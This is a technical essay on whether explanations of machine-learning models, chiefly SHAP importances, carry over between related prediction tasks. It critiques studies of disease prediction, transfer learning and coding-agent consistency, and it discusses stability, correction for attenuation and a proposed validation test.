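An explanation can describe a model correctly and still be misleading about the disease. Low blood sugar is unlikely to raise the risk of heart disease. Wang and colleagues used a relatively balanced sample of 3,310 people from an American health survey, and the high average scores suggest that these diseases were far more common in it than in the general population. People without diabetes may have been more likely to be included because they had heart disease, in which case low blood sugar would predict heart disease without causing it. The linear explanations are also approximations, with an R² of 0.72 to 0.74 against the neural network's predictions.

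The existence of a set of scales also doesn't show that two tasks are related, because some set of scales will turn any nonzero weights into any other weights. The relevant measure is how many scales are close to 1, and here three of the six are. Scaling can't introduce a feature whose original weight is zero, because its weight would still be zero.

### Teaching people what changes

Wang and colleagues tested whether the scales help people who already understand one model to understand another. They recruited 400 people online for two pairs of tasks. One pair was diabetes and heart disease, and the other was fine and coarse air pollution. Everyone saw explanations for the first task. For the second, they saw no explanation, the first task's explanation, a separate explanation, or the first task's weights with the scales.

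People who saw the scales were best at estimating the output of the second explanation, for both health and pollution. They were also best at judging how much each weight had changed. According to the abstract, they recalled the weights best too, but the table of results shows no advantage over separate explanations for the second task's weights. People also didn't find the scales significantly easier to use.

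In a smaller study of 16 students, those who had no explanation for the second task tended to reuse the weights from the first. Some students who saw the scales found them useful for comparing diseases, while others preferred separate explanations because they were simpler.

### Similar explanations as a sign of related tasks

Some researchers use the similarity of explanations to measure how related two tasks are. This could save computing time in transfer learning, where a model trained on one task becomes the starting point for another. *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps* (2019) reports that vision tasks with similar attribution maps, which mark the influential parts of an image, tend to transfer well to each other. It averages over many images because single images can mislead.

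Pugantsov and McCreadie (2022), in *Identifying Suitable Tasks for Inductive Transfer Through the Analysis of Feature Attributions*, tried to predict which pairs of labels would work well for transfer. They used 12 labels for documents about disasters, such as requests to move people or reports of emerging threats, and trained the language model BERT on each label separately. For every pair, they counted the words per document that strongly favoured the label in both models, using an attribution method called conductance instead of SHAP. A second model made the predictions from these counts and the accuracy of the single-label models.

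Counting shared words improved the predictions when the researchers considered 40 or more of the top-ranked pairs, but made them slightly worse for the top five or ten. The main result is that the method cut training time by 83.5%, from 60.6 hours to 10, while lowering the average F1 score by only 0.034. (F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.)

That loss of 0.034 cancels the whole benefit of transfer, since the best pairs had an average F1 of 0.320 and models trained without transfer had 0.286. With 30 hours of training, the average was 0.300, which keeps a little under half of the benefit. Shared words seem to carry some information about which tasks are related, since including them raised the best F1 found after ten attempts by 8%. But they are a rough guide. A low count of shared words is a reason to try another pair of tasks, but it isn't evidence that either explanation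 is wrong.

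## Coding agents compared within and across problems

A coding agent is a language model that fixes bugs by reading files, editing them and running tests. Software called a scaffold carries out its commands and returns the results. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) uses SHAP values to measure how consistently such agents behave.

The "tasks" in the paper's title are coding problems, each a bug to fix. The same predictor is used for every problem to predict whether the agent will succeed. The study therefore measures variation in how agents behave. It doesn't test whether an explanation transfers between prediction tasks, which the comparison of Alzheimer's diagnosis and prognosis was meant to test.

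### From a run to a consistency score

Banerjee and Raichura took 9,191 runs by six agents from two public datasets and processed them in four steps:

1. Describe each run by twelve features, including its number of steps, the length of its messages, how often it hit errors or repeated itself, and the shares of steps spent searching, viewing, editing and testing.
2. Train a LightGBM model on these features to predict whether the run fixed the bug. Its AUC in five-fold cross-validation was 0.690.
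3. Explain each prediction with TreeSHAP, using the model that did not train on that run. This gives twelve SHAP values per run, in log-odds.
4. Compare every pair of runs by the same agent and average the similarities. The result is the Behavioral Consistency Metric (BCM).

The similarity of two lists of SHAP values, $a$ and $b$, is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

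The cosine between two lists of SHAP values is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose three runs have SHAP values of (0.3, 0.4), (0.4, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0.3) for two features. Each list has a vector length of 0.5, so the first two runs have a cosine of (0.12 + 0.12)/0.25 = 0.96. The third has a cosine of 0 with the first and −0.28 with the second. The BCM is the mean of the three cosines, (0.96 + 0 − 0.28)/3 = 0.23. Cosine ignores length, so dividing the third run's SHAP values by 100 would leave the score unchanged, even though that run's features would then barely move the prediction from its average.

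The global score uses all of an agent's runs. The within-problem score is the BCM computed separately for each problem the agent attempted at least three times, then averaged over those problems. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Agent | Runs | Success rate | Global BCM | Within-problem BCM | Problems with three or more runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 946 | 43% | 0.833 (0.800–0.864) | 0.807 (0.720–0.879) | 60 |
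| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,938 | 38% | 0.766 (0.744–0.784) | 0.564 (0.457–0.666) | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 116 | 25% | 0.814 (0.713–0.906) | 0.897 (0.819–0.967) | 4 |
| Llama-405B | 1,191 | 26% | 0.071 (0.056–0.090) | 0.348 (0.291–0.405) | 100 |
| Llama-70B | 2,000 | 17% | 0.065 (0.059–0.073) | 0.305 (0.238–0.374) | 132 |
| Llama-8B | 2,000 | 15% | 0.086 (0.073–0.103) | 0.319 (0.272–0.364) | 261 |

GPT-4o and Llama-405B each fixed about a quarter of their bugs, but GPT-4o scored 0.814 for global consistency, meaning consistency across problems, while Llama-405B scored 0.071. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that consistency is separate from success. Their main finding is that the Llama agents are "locally reproducible yet globally fragmented", meaning that they behave fairly similarly when they repeat a problem but not across different problems.

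All six agents use superseded models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are more useful for judging the measure than for choosing an agent.

### Why the two scores differ

An agent could have SHAP values of (0.3, 0.4) in every run of one problem and (−0.4, 0.3) in every run of another. Its within-problem score would be 1, but the cosine similarity between runs of different problems would be 0. The Llama scores show this pattern much more weakly.

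"Locally reproducible" overstates how stable the SHAP values are across runs of the same problem. If each list of SHAP values is rescaled to length 1, then with many runs the global BCM is the squared length of the average list, and 1 minus the BCM is the variance around that average. For Llama-405B, the total variance is 1 − 0.071 = 0.929, and the variance among runs of the same problem is 1 − 0.348 = 0.652. If the 100 repeated problems are typical, about 70% of the total variance occurs among runs of the same problem. For the two smaller Llama agents, the figure is about 74%.

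Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the opposite pattern, with a lower score within problems (0.564) than overall (0.766). This is odd, because two attempts at one bug should be at least as similar as attempts at two different bugs. Let $\mu_t$ be the average rescaled list for problem $t$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of $\mu_t$ over all $T$ problems. If repeated runs are independent, the expected within-problem score is the average of $\|\mu_t\|^2$, and the expected similarity between randomly chosen problems is $\|\bar\mu\|^2$. The difference can't be negative:

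$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|\mu_t\|^2 - \|\bar\mu\|^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|\mu_t - \bar\mu\|^2 \ge 0$$

The within-problem score can be clearly lower than the global score only if the two scores cover different problems or the repeats are not independent. The global score covers all 2,938 runs, but the within-problem score covers only 60 problems. Suppose 900 of an agent's 1,000 runs have identical SHAP vectors and the other 100 have vectors pointing in random directions. If only the problems in the random group were repeated, the global score would be about 0.9² = 0.81 and the within-problem score about 0. Recomputing Claude's global score on just the 60 repeated problems would show whether something like this happened.

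Some of the repeats may also have had different instructions. The Claude runs come from *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), which described the same 600 bugs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in four ways: a fixed template, the code and output of a failing test, the original issue, and text written by a language model. If the 60 problems include some of these bugs, the within-problem scores for those problems partly measure how the agent responds to different descriptions.

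### Being far from average looks like consistency

SHAP values are relative to an average prediction, in this case over runs by all six agents. This affects the BCM even if the predictor is perfect. Suppose only the number of steps matters, shorter runs are more likely to succeed, and the average run has 50 steps. An agent whose runs take 20 to 40 steps always gets a positive SHAP value, so its BCM is 1. An agent whose runs take 40 to 60 steps varies by the same amount, but its SHAP value is positive about half the time and negative otherwise, so its BCM is about 0. Adding a third agent with very long runs could raise the average to 70 steps, and the second agent's BCM would rise to 1 without any change in its behaviour.

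The real data look somewhat like this. When Banerjee and Raichura clustered the SHAP values, the Claude and GPT-4o runs fell mostly into a group of short runs averaging 21 steps. The Llama runs were spread over three groups, one of which averaged 104 steps.

An agent can also score low because some of its problems are harder than others. The SHAP values of a promising run sum to a positive number, and those of an unpromising run to a negative one, so a pair with one of each will often have a negative cosine. According to Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, which describes the source of the Llama runs, successful runs averaged 31 steps and unsuccessful ones 58. An agent might follow the same plan every time and need longer for hard bugs. Similarly, a hospital's risk model gives different explanations for healthy and sick patients, but that doesn't make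 the model fragmented.

### Recognizing the agent instead of its behaviour

Banerjee and Raichura repeated the global analysis with the standardized features instead of SHAP values, and the large gap disappeared. All six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Claude and GPT-4o agents no longer ranked above the Llama agents. Banerjee and Raichura take this to mean that SHAP identifies the behaviour that matters for success, which the raw features obscure.

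The gap may instead exist because the predictor learned to identify the agents. The success rates in the table imply that a predictor given only the name of the agent that produced each run would have an AUC of about 0.65, not far below the actual 0.690. If some features identify a run as Claude's, they will raise the prediction in nearly every Claude run, and those runs will have similar SHAP values.

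Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge this possibility but did not test it. It could be tested by shuffling the success labels among each agent's own runs, retraining the predictor and recomputing the scores. Shuffling would preserve each agent's success rate but remove any link between its behaviour and its success. If Claude still scored around 0.8 and Llama around 0.07, the gap would not be evidence about success-related behaviour.

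The predictor could probably distinguish the two groups easily, because their runs come from datasets that differ in many ways. The table combines details from Yang and colleagues, Nebius' account of the Llama runs, and a dataset comparison in Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*.

| | Claude and GPT-4o runs | Llama runs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Synthetic bugs | Real GitHub issues |
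| Code repositories | 129 | 1,202 |
| Longest run | 151 turns | 408 turns |
| Temperature (randomness in choosing words) | Mostly 0 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Models | As released | Many fine-tuned between rounds of data collection |

The within-problem scores hold difficulty constant only between runs by the same agent. They don't compare Claude and Llama at equal difficulty, because the two groups worked on different bugs. The Llama agents' higher temperature could also make them less repeatable.

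Banerjee and Raichura name the scaffold as the main confound because all the Llama agents ran on SWE-agent. But Yang and colleagues also used SWE-agent for Claude and GPT-4o, so the difference may have been in its version or settings. Nebius first wrote that it had used SWE-agent for the Llama runs, but its later comparison lists the scaffold for those runs as closed-source.

Scaffolds can change behaviour a great deal without changing success much. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models on 50 problems with three scaffolds. For the same model, the tokens (pieces of text) processed per solved problem differed up to about 40-fold across scaffolds, while success rates differed by at most eight percentage points.

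A scaffold can even reverse whether a behaviour goes with success or failure. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, analysed 64,380 runs by 126 combinations of model and scaffold. Fewer errors went with success in 47 combinations and with failure in 48. The scaffold explained 64% of the variation in how run length related to success, compared with 10% for the model family, although randomly assigned scaffold labels would explain about 33% on average. A predictor trained on several agents has to average such conflicting relationships or use other features to distinguish the agents.

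### Choices the study did not test

The scores depend on the predictor, the attribution method, the twelve features and the use of cosine similarity. Banerjee and Raichura varied none of these except in their comparison with raw features. They consider the order of the agents more reliable than the size of the gaps, but the order also changed when they used raw features. A different predictor could change it again, given how much Thackshanaramana's SHAP rankings depended on the type of model.

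GPT-4o's within-problem score of 0.897 is the highest in the table but is based on only four problems, and Banerjee and Raichura advise against interpreting it. The score's confidence interval comes from resampling those four problems, which allows only 35 distinct combinations.

They also divided the problems by difficulty and found no clear pattern. Llama-405B's score rose from 0.085 on easy problems to 0.293 on hard ones, while Llama-70B's fell from 0.213 to 0.066. The hard problems were those that no run had solved, so some may have been impossible.

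### Repeated runs of the same problem

Most studies of agent consistency run an agent on one problem repeatedly and compare the runs directly, without a predictor or SHAP. They often use many more runs than the minimum of three used for the within-problem BCM. For example, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs of one coding problem for each pairing it tested.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 problems. An agent's overall success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst of ten rounds. Setting the temperature to 0, which is supposed to prevent such variation, did not remove it. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

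Consistent behaviour often goes with correct answers. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching documents. Models were right 82% to 87% of the time when they used at most two different action sequences across the ten runs on a question, and 41% to 65% of the time when they used four or more. Much of this gap comes from differences in how hard the questions were. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a similar gap for agents that call software tools, which were correct 90.2% of the time when the tool sequence was consistent and 61.2% when it was not.

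How consistent an agent looks depends on what researchers compare. Researchers at Princeton University report that agents choose similar types of action from run to run but vary the order. The BCM would miss much of this variation because most of its twelve features ignore order. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) measured the number of steps, the sequence of commands and the final code changes over five runs of 50 coding problems, and found that consistency in the number of steps barely predicted consistency in the other two.

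Mehta also compared code changes within and across problems, using the problems where an agent submitted a fix in all five runs and every fix failed. GPT-5 met this condition on 19 of the 50 problems. Its failed fixes had an average text similarity of 0.27 within a problem and 0.01 between problems. Different bugs need different fixes, so the low similarity between problems is not a flaw. Within a problem, the agent kept making much the same mistake, so the similarity there was not useful.

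## Why stability within one task does not establish transfer

Stability traditionally means robustness to a different training sample from the same population, as Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps (2022) note in *Why predicting risk can’t identify ‘risk factors’*. Suppose a hospital retrains its diagnosis model on a hundred resamples and the same five features come out on top every time. Those features may also lead in a model for a related outcome, such as which patients will get worse, but the resamples are no evidence of this, because they would have given the same result whatever the other model relied on. Most researchers who report stable explanations likewise have evidence from only one task.

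### Two different comparisons

The global importances from one trained model form a list of numbers, which we can write as

$$\phi_A^{(r)} = \mu_A + e_A^{(r)}$$

Here $\phi_A^{(r)}$ is the list from a model trained for task $A$ on sample $r$, $\mu_A$ is the average list over all samples of that size, and $e_A^{(r)}$ is the deviation due to this particular sample. Let $\sigma_A^2$ be the average squared length of that deviation. If the samples are independent, the average squared distance between two models for the same task is

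$$D_{AA} = 2\sigma_A^2$$

and the average squared distance between a model for task $A$ and a model for task $B$ is

$$D_{AB} = \|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$$

Both models share the typical explanation $\mu_A$, so it cancels out of $D_{AA}$. Resampling stability therefore depends only on $\sigma_A^2$ and doesn't measure the distance between $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, which transfer depends on. For example, deleting every record of outcome $B$ would not change the hospital's stability score for outcome $A$.

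### Two stable rankings in opposite order

Suppose that three independent, standardized features determine two outcomes, apart from some noise:

$$y_A = 2x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3 + \text{noise}$$

$$y_B = 0.5x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 + \text{noise}$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst fits a linear regression for each outcome, using 10,000 cases. Each coefficient then has a standard error of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. If the features all have the same distribution, ranking them by global importance gives the same order as ranking them by coefficient size.

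The smallest gap between two coefficients in either model is 0.5, which is 35 times its standard error of 0.014, so nearly every resample will rank the features in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ for outcome $A$ and $x_3, x_2, x_1$ for outcome $B$. The Spearman correlation between feature rankings is 1 for two models of the same outcome and −1 for models of different outcomes. The average squared distance between the coefficients is 0.0006 within a task and 4.5006 between tasks.

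These two outcomes depend on the same three features, each of which raises both, and their correlation is 0.48. Someone who checked only the direction of each feature's effect would find perfect agreement, as in all of Guillén and Frias-Martinez's comparisons.

The leading feature can change even when the tasks are much more alike. If the coefficients for outcome $B$ were 1.4, 1.6 and 0.5, the two models' predictions would have a correlation of 0.93, but $x_2$ would rank first for outcome $B$ by 14 standard errors.

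Psychologists face the same situation when they compare people instead of features. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* includes two measures that are each highly reliable but correlate poorly with each other.

### Stability as a ceiling

Within-task stability still matters for transfer, because noise can hide agreement between tasks. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, who also gave his name to the rank correlation, worked out by how much:

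$$r_{AB} = \rho_{AB}\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

Here $r_{AB}$ is the observed correlation between the importances for tasks A and B, $\rho_{AB}$ is the correlation without noise, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities of the importances for each task. Reliability is the share of the variance between features that is not noise. An analyst can estimate it by correlating the importances from two models trained for the same task on independent samples.

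Suppose that in each of two tasks, the true importances have a variance of 3 across features and independent noise adds 2, so the reliability is 3/5 = 0.6. If the true importances are identical in both tasks, their covariance is 3. The noise doesn't change the covariance, but it raises each variance to 5, so the observed correlation is also 3/5 = 0.6. A reader could mistake this for partial transfer, although the two lists differ only because of noise. The correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_A R_B}$, where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two tasks' reliabilities, and recovers the true correlation of 1.

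High stability within each task therefore makes a cross-task result informative, whether or not the explanations transfer. In the example with the reversed rankings, both reliabilities are above 0.999, so noise cannot have caused the reversal. If both reliabilities were 0.2, even perfect transfer would produce a correlation of only 0.2.

The ceiling is correct only if it accounts for every kind of noise that makes the compared explanations differ. Biologists long underestimated how closely a yeast cell's protein levels follow its levels of mRNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions for making a protein. Csárdi, Franks and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, found a median correlation of 0.54 between published measurements of the two. Repeated measurements within one study had median correlations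 of 0.97 for mRNA and 0.93 for protein. Using those as reliabilities would give a ceiling of 0.95, and the gap between 0.54 and 0.95 would seem to reflect a real difference between mRNA and protein levels rather than noise.

But mRNA and protein were usually measured in separate studies, and measurements of the same molecule in separate studies correlated at only 0.62 and 0.57. This limits the correlation that could be observed between mRNA and protein to about 0.6, not far above the observed 0.54. After accounting for noise and missing data, Csárdi and colleagues estimated the true correlation at 0.93.

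Rerunning SHAP with a new seed, or retraining on overlapping folds, tests whether explanations are repeatable within one study, but not how much they change with a different algorithm. In Thackshanaramana's tests, the SHAP explanations of XGBoost and a random forest trained for the same task had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.61. If a study used XGBoost for diagnosis and a random forest for prognosis and found a correlation of 0.6, the change of task might have had no effect.

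### Where the correction goes wrong

Spearman's formula assumes that errors are added to the true values and are independent of those values and of each other. SHAP importances can violate these assumptions, and *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) shows how inaccurate correlations can become when real measurements do so.

Errors are unlikely to be independent if both models learn from the same patients. Suppose the true importances for two tasks are unrelated, with the same variances as before, but the tasks share half of the noise variance. The covariance between the observed importances is then 1, so their correlation is 1/5 = 0.2. The correction raises it to 0.33, which makes the spurious agreement look stronger.

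Errors also depend on the true values. Global importance can't be negative, so the estimate for a feature with no effect can only be too high. Similarly, the feature that truly ranks first can only be ranked too low. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so applying it to ranks is an approximation.

Even when the assumptions hold, the corrected value can be very imprecise. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated psychological tests with realistic amounts of noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, the maximum for a real correlation. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, repeats a warning that the correction is no substitute for precise measurement.

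Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives a standard error that allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities as well:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{s^2}{R_A R_B} + \frac{\hat\rho^2}{4}\left(\frac{s_A^2}{R_A^2} + \frac{s_B^2}{R_B^2}\right)$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the corrected correlation and $s$, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard errors of the observed correlation and the two reliabilities. Take two models with 20 features, an observed correlation of 0.36 and reliabilities of 0.6, each based on a single pair of models. The corrected correlation is 0.6, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 1.

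That interval treats the 20 features as a sample from a larger set. Someone who cares only about these 20 should resample patients instead, which may give a narrower interval. In either case, a corrected correlation should be reported with an interval.

### The argument from shared causes

Knowledge of the diseases, which resampling alone doesn't provide, could support the hospital's expectation. Diabetes and heart disease share causes. A feature that stays important in every resample is less likely to be a fluke, and if it reflects a shared cause, it should matter for the other disease too. In the example from Wang and colleagues, body mass index had the same weight for both diseases.

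This is a good reason to expect some overlap. It isn't enough to expect the same ranking, because the outcomes with reversed rankings shared all their causes. The causes must also have the same relative strength in both tasks. In a linear model, this means

$$\mathbf{w}_B = \kappa\,\mathbf{w}_A$$

with a single positive number $\kappa$ for every feature. The equation would hold if all the features affected both outcomes through one quantity, such as the overall severity of a disease. The reversed rankings instead need a separate multiplier for each feature: 0.25, 1 and 4. Wang and colleagues call tasks related if some features have similar effects on both, which leaves room for the others to differ.

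The features must also vary by similar amounts among the people whose predictions the analyst explains, because a feature's global importance depends on its spread as well as its weight. If one task covers only people with mild impairment, a feature that varies little among them can lose its top rank even though its effect is unchanged.

Many useful features are consequences of a disease rather than causes. Trouble paying bills can be a sign that someone has dementia now, but it doesn't make the dementia progress. Such a feature may also predict decline if people who are already impaired tend to decline faster, but that needs separate evidence. For explanations to transfer, the models also have to use the features in similar ways, which near-duplicate features can prevent, since one model may rely on ADAS11 and the other on ADAS13.

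If all these premises hold, the explanations will transfer because of them. Stability adds only that the analyst has estimated each explanation precisely.

A different premise would make transfer certain without any knowledge of causes. Biccari and colleagues prove that if two models' predictions never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, no SHAP value differs by more than $2\varepsilon$. If the predicted risks are always within 1 percentage point of each other, two features whose SHAP values are more than 4 points apart must keep their order. (The proof uses conditional SHAP. With marginal SHAP, the predictions would also have to be close for the hybrid patients.)

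Few pairs of tasks have models whose predictions are this similar. A single patient with a 5% risk of having dementia now and a 60% risk of having it in four years raises the limit to 110 points, which rules out almost nothing. If two models made nearly identical predictions for everyone, there would be little reason to have both.

### A test that could show transfer

A direct test needs patients whose records include both outcomes, and one set of features known at the same date. Researchers could then proceed as follows:

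1. Divide the patients at random into three parts, two for training and one to explain.
2. In each training part, train models for both outcomes, with several seeds and several kinds of model.
3. Compute SHAP values for the patients in the third part, with the same background rows, version of SHAP and output scale for every model.
4. Compare explanations only between models from different training parts.
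5. Repeat with new random divisions.

With 50 divisions, five seeds and three kinds of model, this requires training 3,000 models (50 × 2 parts × 2 outcomes × 5 × 3), which is feasible for most tabular data.

Training the models for different outcomes on separate sets of patients prevents them from learning the same chance patterns. It also avoids a weakness of the bootstrap. Bootstrap samples all come from one dataset and share its chance patterns, so averaging over even a thousand of them doesn't remove the resulting error.

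Brain researchers use the same idea. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* describes a ceiling based on the correlation $r$ between two separate halves of the data, adjusted for the smaller samples with the formula $2r/(1+r)$, which turns 0.6 into 0.75. The SHAP test can skip this adjustment if the comparisons within and between tasks all use training subsets of the same size. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* combines the reliability of brain measurements with the variation between separately trained copies of a network. Including several seeds in the SHAP test accounts for the same variation between copies.

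The table gives invented results, as average correlations between global importances.

| Models compared | Same kind of model | Different kinds of model |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Prognosis and prognosis | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Diagnosis and prognosis | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Diagnosis and prognosis, outcomes shuffled before training | 0.20 | 0.10 |

For models of the same kind, the ceiling is √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.75, and the cross-task correlation of 0.50 is two thirds of it. For different kinds of model, the ceiling is 0.57, and the cross-task correlation is about 0.7 of it. Changing the task therefore lowers agreement by about a third in both cases. The shuffled outcomes give the floor, as they would have for the gut-bacteria cohorts. A cross-task correlation of 0.20 would have shown only that the algorithm tends to rank certain features highly whatever it predicts.

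The researchers should then repeat the test without features close to the label, such as the CDR scores in the Alzheimer's study. If the cross-task correlation fell to 0.25 while the ceiling stayed at 0.75, most of the agreement would have come from those scores. They would need to recompute the ceiling and the floor, because models without their best features may have noisier explanations.

The squared distances from the start of this section offer a way to separate task differences from noise without dividing by uncertain reliabilities:

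$$\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2 = D_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}(D_{AA} + D_{BB})$$

For this calculation, the importances in each model should add up to 1, so that a difference in overall size doesn't count as a difference between tasks. Suppose the average squared distance is 0.020 between diagnosis models, 0.030 between prognosis models and 0.050 between the tasks. The average within a task is then 0.025, so the task accounts for 0.050 − 0.025 = 0.025, half of the observed distance. For a confidence interval, the researchers can repeat the whole procedure on bootstrap samples of patients, provided that all copies of a patient go into the same part.

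A difference that remains after these checks is not necessarily a fault. The test can show that the explanations differ by more than noise, but a doctor still has to judge whether the difference makes sense.

### From one pair of tasks to many

One pair of outcomes can't show whether stable explanations transfer in general. Markus and colleagues have already built much of what a larger test would need. They combined seven health databases, three definitions of the target population and 28 definitions of nine outcomes, including heart attack, appendicitis and two kinds of stroke. This gave 588 labelled datasets, from which they developed more than 450 models with Lasso regression. Within each database and population, all outcomes shared the same patients and candidate features.

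Markus and colleagues found that the most important features changed mostly with the database and much less with the definition of the population or outcome. So a small change to the label, such as counting only strokes treated in hospital, may barely affect which features matter most. But they calculated stability separately for each of the nine outcomes, and from the features Lasso selected rather than from SHAP values, so the results don't show whether an explanation for one outcome holds for another. They also found that feature selection was more consistent when more patients had the outcome, so the highest achievable stability will usually be lower for a rare outcome than for a common one.

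Nine outcomes form 36 pairs, enough for a first test of the hospital's reasoning. If stability within a task were evidence of transfer, the explanations for two outcomes should agree more when each is more stable. But uncorrected correlations would show this pattern even if the reasoning were wrong, because noise lowers agreement both within and between tasks. The researchers would have to correct for noise first and then check whether any relationship remained.
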